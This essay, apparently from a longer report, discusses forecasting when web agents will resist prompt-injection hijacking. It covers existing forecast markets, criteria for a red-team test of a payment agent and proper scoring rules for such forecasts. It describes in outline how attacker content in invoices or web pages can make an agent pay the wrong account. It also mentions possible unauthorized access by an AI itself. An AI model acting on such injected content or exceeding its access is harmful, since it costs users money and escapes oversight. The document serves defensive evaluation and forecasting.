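No forecasting platform appears to have a question on when the remaining risk from web agents will fall below a stated limit for payments, private data or other high-stakes work. The closest question, *[Carlini questions] Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*, is on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. "Open-weight SOTA" means a leading model that anyone can download. The question also covers prompt injection. In September 2025, the probabilities of such a system existing by 1 January were 22% for 2026, 51% for 2027, 57% for 2028, 76% for 2029 and 83% for 2030.

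To meet the criteria, a model must have been out for a while, people must generally agree that it is hard to break, and no research paper can have shown how to break it. The criteria don't require perfection, and they list Linux and Chrome as examples of software that is reliable enough. But they set no threshold for the attack success rate and don't account for safeguards around the model, which provide much of a finished product's protection.

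The probabilities deserve little weight. Only seven people had traded, and the implied hazard rates are 37% for 2026, 12% for 2027, 44% for 2028 and 29% for 2029. There is no obvious reason for the rate to fall so sharply in 2027 and then almost quadruple in 2028. The 51% for the start of 2027 also looks far too high now, because in September 2026 attackers had between a 24% and a 53% chance of hijacking most non-Claude models on Gray Swan's benchmark within 15 attempts.

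The "Carlini questions" in the title are presumably those of the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) published about 30 questions and asked readers for probabilities on half of them and 90% ranges on the rest. Participants can get a reminder of their answers each January until 2030, to see whether they were confidently wrong or only guessing.

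Another Manifold question, *Computer-use AI agent gets scammed / falls victim to a phishing attack* (2025), was whether this would happen in 2025. Losing money or handing over login details would count, but clicking a phishing link without harm would not. In July 2025 the probability was 86%, with 33 traders. A single case would be enough for a yes, and with enough users even a very secure agent will be scammed at least once, so a high probability is weak evidence of the risk per task.

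Metaculus, which combines its users' probability estimates, has several questions about related harms. *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) covers systems "outside its designated environment". In July 2025, the median forecast from 14 forecasters was 10 July 2028, and the middle half of the distribution ran from January 2027 to May 2030. The wording doesn't mention an attacker, so misconduct by the AI itself could presumably also count.

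For mass harm, Metaculus users gave a 1% chance to an infrastructure disaster caused by AI, on a question that dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) wrote and that resolved "No" in January 2025. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave an 11% chance that a cyberattack on AI systems would cause a significant power blackout in the United States before 2028. Neither figure can be converted into a probability that agents are secure, since there might be no disaster simply because nobody has put an agent in charge of the grid.

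The research company Gartner publishes predictions with percentages that are easy to misread. Gartner's *Emerging Tech Impact Radar* predicts that, through 2029, more than half of successful attacks on AI agents will use prompt injection to exploit access control problems. This is a share of successful attacks, so it could be correct whether ten attacks succeed each year or ten million. In April, Gartner (2026) predicted that a quarter of companies' generative AI applications will have at least five minor security incidents a year by 2028. This prediction is more useful because it forecasts frequency, but it covers all kinds of generative AI applications and only minor incidents.

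Researchers have mostly made predictions without probabilities. In Jagielski's poll, 12 people named malicious code as the worst outcome they expected in 2025, 11 named stolen data and three named money. Only one mentioned defences, which Jagielski took as an implicit prediction by the rest that nobody would solve prompt injection that year. Only Zhang estimated the damage, guessing it would be less than $10 million by the end of 2025.

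In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) made two relevant forecasts. He predicted that developers would "solve sandboxing", meaning that people could run untrusted code without risking the rest of their computer. He also predicted a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents, named after the 1986 space shuttle accident, in which unsafe practices that people have got used to finally cause a disaster. Willison admitted that he had predicted a headline-grabbing injection attack every six months and had been wrong each time. Those failed predictions are a reason to lower the probability of a disaster in any one year, but they don't show that agents are secure.

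Expert opinion has also shifted quickly. In August 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Schneier as saying there were "zero agentic AI systems" secure against these attacks. Eleven months later, Schneier wrote that developers were getting much better at blocking specific cases. He gave no date or probability for secure agents in either statement, so readers can't tell how much his forecast changed.

Developers and security agencies have not named a date either. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet", which compares it with earlier models, not with a limit. OpenAI and David C of the National Cyber Security Centre have expressed doubts about a complete solution, but those doubts are about eliminating the problem and are not direct estimates of the probability that agents will never meet a limit of 0.01%.

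## How to score the forecasts

People can check a doubt about agent security only if it comes with a probability, such as 26% by the end of 2028. To score that forecast, they need resolution criteria and a formula that turns the probability and the outcome into a number.

### Resolution criteria for a payment agent

The table gives the criteria for the payments event. The forecasting question is whether at least one product will have met all of them by the end of a given year.

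| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Product | A web agent on general sale to companies in the United States or the European Union, with its default safeguards and any older model it may switch to |
| Permissions | It reads emailed invoices and web pages, and pays new suppliers up to $5,000 each without asking a person |
| Hijack | An attacker's content causes the agent to pay money that the user doesn't owe, or to pay the wrong account. This counts even if the content contains no instruction, and even if the agent reports the payment |
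| Attackers | They have $200,000 per quarter, at 2026 prices, for pay, computing and prizes. They use the best tools then available and can practise on their own copy of the product |
| Tester | An organisation with no financial ties to the developer. It buys the product through an ordinary account and publishes every result |
| Scenarios | 7,500 new ones per quarter, chosen at random from a pool the developer has not seen, with one attack in each. Scenarios that differ only in wording count once |
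| Threshold | No hijacks in four quarterly tests in a row, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.01% on the attack success rate |
| Duration | 12 consecutive months. A failed test restarts the count, but a new model does not |
| Retired test | If the tester stops, a panel named in advance picks a replacement within 90 days, with the same budget, number of scenarios and threshold. If nobody runs a test for a year, the question closes, and forecasters keep their scores for the years already decided |

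The four quarterly tests cover 30,000 scenarios in total. A single quarter's 7,500 scenarios would support only a looser bound of 0.04%, so if the developer changes the model halfway through the year, the 0.01% bound applies to the year's average, not to the newest model. The budget is about $27 per scenario, so attackers will reuse techniques. The published results should therefore include the number of distinct techniques.

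The threshold assumes that attackers target 1 task in 10. A threshold that moved with the measured exposure rate would follow the real risk more closely, but forecasters would then have to predict exposure as well.

Developers sometimes drop a measure that a forecast depends on. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people, which included a question on whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, so the question had no answer and the median forecast of 40% went unscored.

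### How the wording changes the answer

Two reasonable questions can have opposite answers on the same evidence. In Anthropic's September 2026 browser test, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 with auto mode on, in 1,100 attempts across 110 environments. Compare these wordings:

- "By the end of 2026, a developer will report that attackers hijacked its web agent in fewer than 0.01% of attempts."
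- "By the end of 2026, a test will show with 95% confidence that attackers hijack a web agent in fewer than 0.01% of scenarios."

Anthropic's result of 0% is below 0.01%, so the answer to the first question is yes. The result isn't enough for a yes to the second, because the upper bound from 110 environments is about 2.7%, which is far too high.

A subtler difference in wording can also change how a question resolves. Suppose attackers hijack the payment agent once in the year's 30,000 scenarios. The measured rate is 0.003%, well below the limit, but the 95% upper bound is 0.016%, which is above it. A forecaster who expected the question to use the measured rate could be right about the technology and still be scored as wrong if the question used the upper bound.

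### Scoring a yes-or-no question

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. As *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) defines it, for a forecast p the score is

(p − y)²

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If two forecasters give 20% and 60% for an event that does not happen, they score 0.2² = 0.04 and 0.6² = 0.36.

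The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same two forecasters gave 80% and 40% to the event not happening, so they score −ln 0.8 = 0.22 and −ln 0.4 = 0.92.

Both scores are proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. To see why for the Brier score, take a forecaster who believes the probability is q but states p. The expected score is

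q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the squared term is zero only when p = q. Someone who believes the probability is 30% expects a score of 0.21 if they report 30%, and a worse score of 0.25 if they report 10%.

For the logarithmic score, the expected score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and its slope as p changes is

(p − q) / (p(1 − p))

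The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the minimum is again at p = q.

A score that looks sensible can be improper. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, someone who believed an event had a 30% chance would minimize their expected penalty by forecasting 0%. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, lists a linear score like this among the improper rules that people still commonly use.

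The two proper scores differ most on rare events. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) shows that a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. If agents had a 1% chance of meeting the mass-harm standard, a forecast of 0% would get a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 2.1%. The logarithmic score gives a 0% forecast an infinite penalty if the event happens, so it suits the mass-harm question better, provided that forecasters know the rule and avoid stating 0% or 100% carelessly.

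### Scoring a date

For a date, the ranked probability score adds up the Brier scores of the cumulative probabilities for each year:

RPS = Σ (F(y) − H(y))²

F(y) is the cumulative forecast for the end of year y, and H(y) is 1 if the event has happened by then and 0 otherwise. Since each term is proper, so is the sum.

Suppose forecaster A gives 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 for the ends of 2027 to 2030, while forecaster B expects the event sooner and gives 0.4, 0.7, 0.85 and 0.9. If the event comes in 2029, H is 0, 0, 1 and 1, and A scores

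0.1² + 0.3² + 0.5² + 0.4² = 0.51

| When the event happens | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| 2029 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Not by the end of 2030 | 0.71 | 2.18 |

B does much better if the event comes in 2028 and much worse if it hasn't come by the end of 2030. The score also depends on how far the forecast is from the actual date. A forecaster who was sure of 2028 would get a smaller penalty if the event came in 2029 than in 2030, whereas the logarithmic score would give the same penalty in both cases.

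Improper scores can also mislead people about forecasts of dates. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) simulated 10,000 product failures and five forecasters. One forecaster used all the available information correctly, while another had the same information but predicted failures too early and too confidently. The linear score ranked the overconfident forecaster first. The logarithmic score and the continuous ranked probability score, which replaces the yearly sum with an integral over time, both ranked the better forecaster first.

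### Events that have not happened yet

If no agent has met the criteria by the end of 2028, the terms for 2027 and 2028 are already known. A's add up to 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10 and B's to 0.4² + 0.7² = 0.65. The terms for later years can be added as those years end, so nobody needs to guess when or whether the event will happen. Statisticians call such an outcome right-censored, because they know only that the event comes after a certain time. Taggart and colleagues show that scores cut off at a fixed date remain proper.

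They also show that a forecaster's average date can't be scored fairly under these conditions, although a median can. The average depends on how late the event might come, and an observer in 2030 has no information about that. Organisers should therefore ask for yearly probabilities or a median.

Scoring is harder when observation ends at an unpredictable time, for example because a tester runs out of money. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) extends proper scoring to such cases by working out what the forecast implies about the data people will see. Its result assumes that, given what is known about each case, the reason for stopping is unrelated to when the event would have happened. That assumption would be false if a developer withdrew its product from testing because it expected the product to fail.

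Dropping open questions favours forecasters who expect things to happen early, because a question can resolve yes at any time but can resolve no only at its deadline. Suppose 100 questions each ask whether something will happen by the end of 2030. Thirty of the events will happen, 20 of them by the end of 2028. One forecaster gives 30% for every question and another gives 80%. At the end of 2028, only those 20 questions have resolved, and the first forecaster's average Brier score on them is 0.49, while the second's is 0.04 (lower is better). When all 100 have resolved, the averages are 0.21 and 0.46, so the first forecaster now has the better score.

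In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that some questions used to test AI forecasters give away their answers. One set asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could have resolved by the time of the test only if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of that set and at least 10% of another had this flaw. Paleka and colleagues recommend using a question only if every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of scoring.

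### Questions that resolve within a year

The payments question may stay open for a decade, so forecasters also need questions that give them feedback sooner. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, recommend tournaments on intermediate milestones for similar reasons. These five could all resolve by the end of 2027:

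| Question | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|
| Will Gray Swan's stronger attacker, or a newer version, succeed in under 5% of coding attempts on a model that has no safeguards and answers every request itself? | Whether models are keeping up with attackers |
| Will an outside tester publish a browser attack success rate for an OpenAI or Google product with its safeguards on? | How far Anthropic's results apply to other developers |
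| Will a developer offer at least $10,000 for a working browser hijack and go 90 days without paying anyone? | The cost of finding an attack |
| Will a new scan of Common Crawl find at least three times as many malicious injections as Google found in February 2026? | The exposure rate |
| Will a victim, court or regulator confirm that an injection against a web agent caused a loss above $100,000? | The loss from a hijack |

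Each would need criteria of its own. The most useful are those on which the trend and the historical record disagree.

Forecasters can also state how each answer would change their long forecast. Someone might give a 30% chance that the stronger attacker falls below 5%, a 40% chance of secure payment agents by the end of 2030 if it does, and 15% if it doesn't. Together these imply

0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 15% = 22.5%

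If the same person gives 36% for 2030 when asked directly, at least one of the figures is wrong, and an organiser can point this out years before any of the questions resolve.

People who do well on short questions may not do well on long ones. This needs testing, and the evidence so far is discouraging. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record on earlier questions). By the time of the report, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so picking out the best short-run forecasters would not have settled the disagreement about that risk. This doesn't prove that short-run skill is useless for long questions, because nobody yet knows which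 of the long forecasts were accurate.

For web agents, an organiser could collect short-term and long-term forecasts from the same people in January 2027. A year later, the organiser could rank the forecasters on the short-term questions, then compare that ranking with their long-term scores as each year's part of those scores becomes certain. With 50 forecasters, the correlation would have to be at least about 0.28 to stand out from chance.

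Comparing forecasters' short-run and long-run scores fairly requires several long-run questions that could have different outcomes, including some about other technologies. If the only long-run question is whether a payment agent will qualify by 2030, and none does, the people who gave the lowest probabilities will have the best long-run scores. The correlation between the two sets of scores will then show only whether good short-run forecasters were pessimists.

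### Cases that distort the scores

Developers may train their models to pass the test. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to a public leaderboard that differed substantially from the version it released. The payment criteria therefore require new scenarios each quarter and a product bought through an ordinary account. The tester can also rerun old scenarios that the developer has since seen. If attacks never succeed on the old scenarios but succeed six times in 7,500 on the new ones, the developer has probably trained on the old ones.

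Any question that depends on reported losses is hard to score because some incidents stay hidden. A limit of 1 hijack in 100,000 tasks would allow 100 hijacks in 10 million payments. If there were 300 and victims disclosed one in ten, the public would see 30 and conclude that agents were well within the limit. The payment criteria rely on tests for that reason, but thieves may know attacks that testers don't. Auditors could also check a random sample of real payments against companies' purchase records. They would need about 300,000 payments without a hijack to show that the rate was below the limit. Some thefts are discovered late, so the audit should wait at least six months after the payments.

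A forecast can also influence the event it predicts. If a respected forecaster says agents will soon be secure, banks may deploy them widely, giving thieves more reason to develop attacks. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that proper scores assume forecasts have no such influence.

Suppose the true probability of an event is 50% − 0.4p when the published forecast is p. A forecast of 35.7% would be accurate, because the true probability would also be 35.7%. But the forecaster gets a slightly better expected Brier score by publishing 38.9%, which lowers the true probability to 34.4%. This forecast is too high, but it makes the event less likely and the outcome therefore easier to predict. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper scores can reward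 experts for manipulating the outcome.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if a forecast has limited influence on the outcome of a yes-or-no question, some scoring rules make the forecast with the best expected score arbitrarily close to accurate. No rule can do this for every question with more than two outcomes, such as a choice between several years. One remedy is to ask for separate forecasts, such as one that assumes banks deploy agents widely and one that assumes they don't. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) explains how to score these based on the action people took. An organiser could instead keep the forecasts secret until the question resolves, but then no bank could use them.

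Finally, there will be few outcomes, and most will depend on the same things. Suppose a contest has ten questions about ten developers' agents, and all ten depend on whether one new defence works. A forecaster who thinks the chance is 50% and says so will score 0.25 on every question. Another forecaster has the same belief but says 95% on all ten. The second forecaster has a worse expected score, 0.45, but a 50% chance of scoring 0.0025 and almost certainly winning the contest. Paleka and colleagues describe the same trick with an election that affects many other questions.

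Organisers can discourage this by paying for average performance over several rounds instead of giving a prize for first place. They should also count a group of closely related questions as fewer questions. If the outcomes of ten questions have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the questions are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, by the formula for effective sample size.

### The cost of deploying too early or too late

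The Brier score measures how close a probability was to the outcome, which may matter little to someone who had to make a decision with it. Say that a company must decide now whether to commit to a payment agent for 2029. Committing costs it $900,000 if agents turn out not to be secure enough, and holding back costs it $100,000 in lost savings if they are. On average, committing is cheaper when

(1 − p) × $900,000 < p × $100,000

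which means when p is above 90%. Forecasts of 20% and 60% would both lead the company to hold back, so they are equally good for it whatever happens, even though their Brier scores differ ninefold if the event fails to occur. Forecasts of 85% and 95% look similar but lead to opposite decisions.

*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes scores based on a cut-off like this. They are proper, because a forecaster can't gain by misstating a belief, but not strictly proper, because every probability on the same side of the cut-off gets the same score. A forecaster judged only by such a score would have no reason to work out whether the probability was 20% or 60%.

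If the costs of the two mistakes are scaled to add up to 1, the Brier score is twice the average cost over all possible cut-offs. It therefore suits a forecast for the general public, whose costs the forecaster doesn't know. A bank that knows its own costs learns more from a score that uses them.

The costs of launching too early or too late can reverse the ranking of forecasts A and B. Suppose the company must fix a launch date now, and each year early costs it $900,000 while each year late costs $100,000. Its average cost is lowest if it chooses the date by which the forecast probability reaches 90%. That date is the end of 2030 under forecast B and at least a year later under forecast A. If agents become secure at the end of 2029, B costs the company $100,000 and A costs at least $200,000, although A had the better ranked probability score. If agents become secure at the end of 2031, B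 costs $900,000.

A forecaster's record should therefore include a general accuracy score and, if the forecast is meant for a particular user, the loss to that user from relying on it. The values used to calculate that loss must be set before the outcome is known, because anyone who chose them afterwards could make almost any forecast look best.

### How accurate forecasters have been

Evidence on the longest-range forecasts is weak. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2015 analysis of 95 predictions about when AI would reach various goals. It found that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past forecasts that had failed. Most of the predictions were informal and had vague targets.

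More recent forecasts had clearer criteria, and most underestimated AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress AI actually made on four benchmarks, and experts gave 24.6%. They overestimated progress in climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule either. Anyone scoring forecasts about web agents should include rules like these for comparison.

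One-year forecasts of benchmark scores have been better. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. For OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the median forecast was 60%, and the best model scored 72.6%. Forecasts of real-world outcomes were worse. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of three AI companies was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

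The same survey included three questions about whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for cybersecurity, for biological and similar threats, and for model autonomy. The median forecasts were 60%, 30% and 65%, and all three happened. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three related questions are far too few to judge the forecasters, but they are closer to a question about security than questions about benchmark scores are.

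In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed the 18 months to October 2026 and found that forecasts by superforecasters, experts and Todd had mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who had come third in the 2025 forecasting survey, admitted that a forecast made in January already looked much too low in March.

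Open Philanthropy had earlier found no consistent bias in Metaculus tournament questions about AI, so underestimation is not universal. The grading can also be disputed. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that one measure of coding ability was advancing at 1.04 times the pace the project had forecast, or 0.66 times the pace shown in a graph it had published with an error. Forecasters should therefore archive the exact numbers they want scored.

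AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, the gap was about 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, a limitation the institute acknowledges.

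That skill may not carry over to web agents. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when researchers tested them about a year earlier. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters also gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

The payments date shouldn't be moved forward just because forecasters have underestimated AI. Better AI also helps attackers, and security may not improve as fast as ability. In a contest that began in August 2021, forecasters expected AI to score 12.7% on a set of mathematics problems by June 2022, and it scored 50.3%. They also expected the best model to classify 70.4% of deliberately altered images correctly, but it classified only 66.6% correctly. That was the contest's only benchmark for resistance to attack, and the only one of its four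 benchmarks on which progress was slower than forecast.
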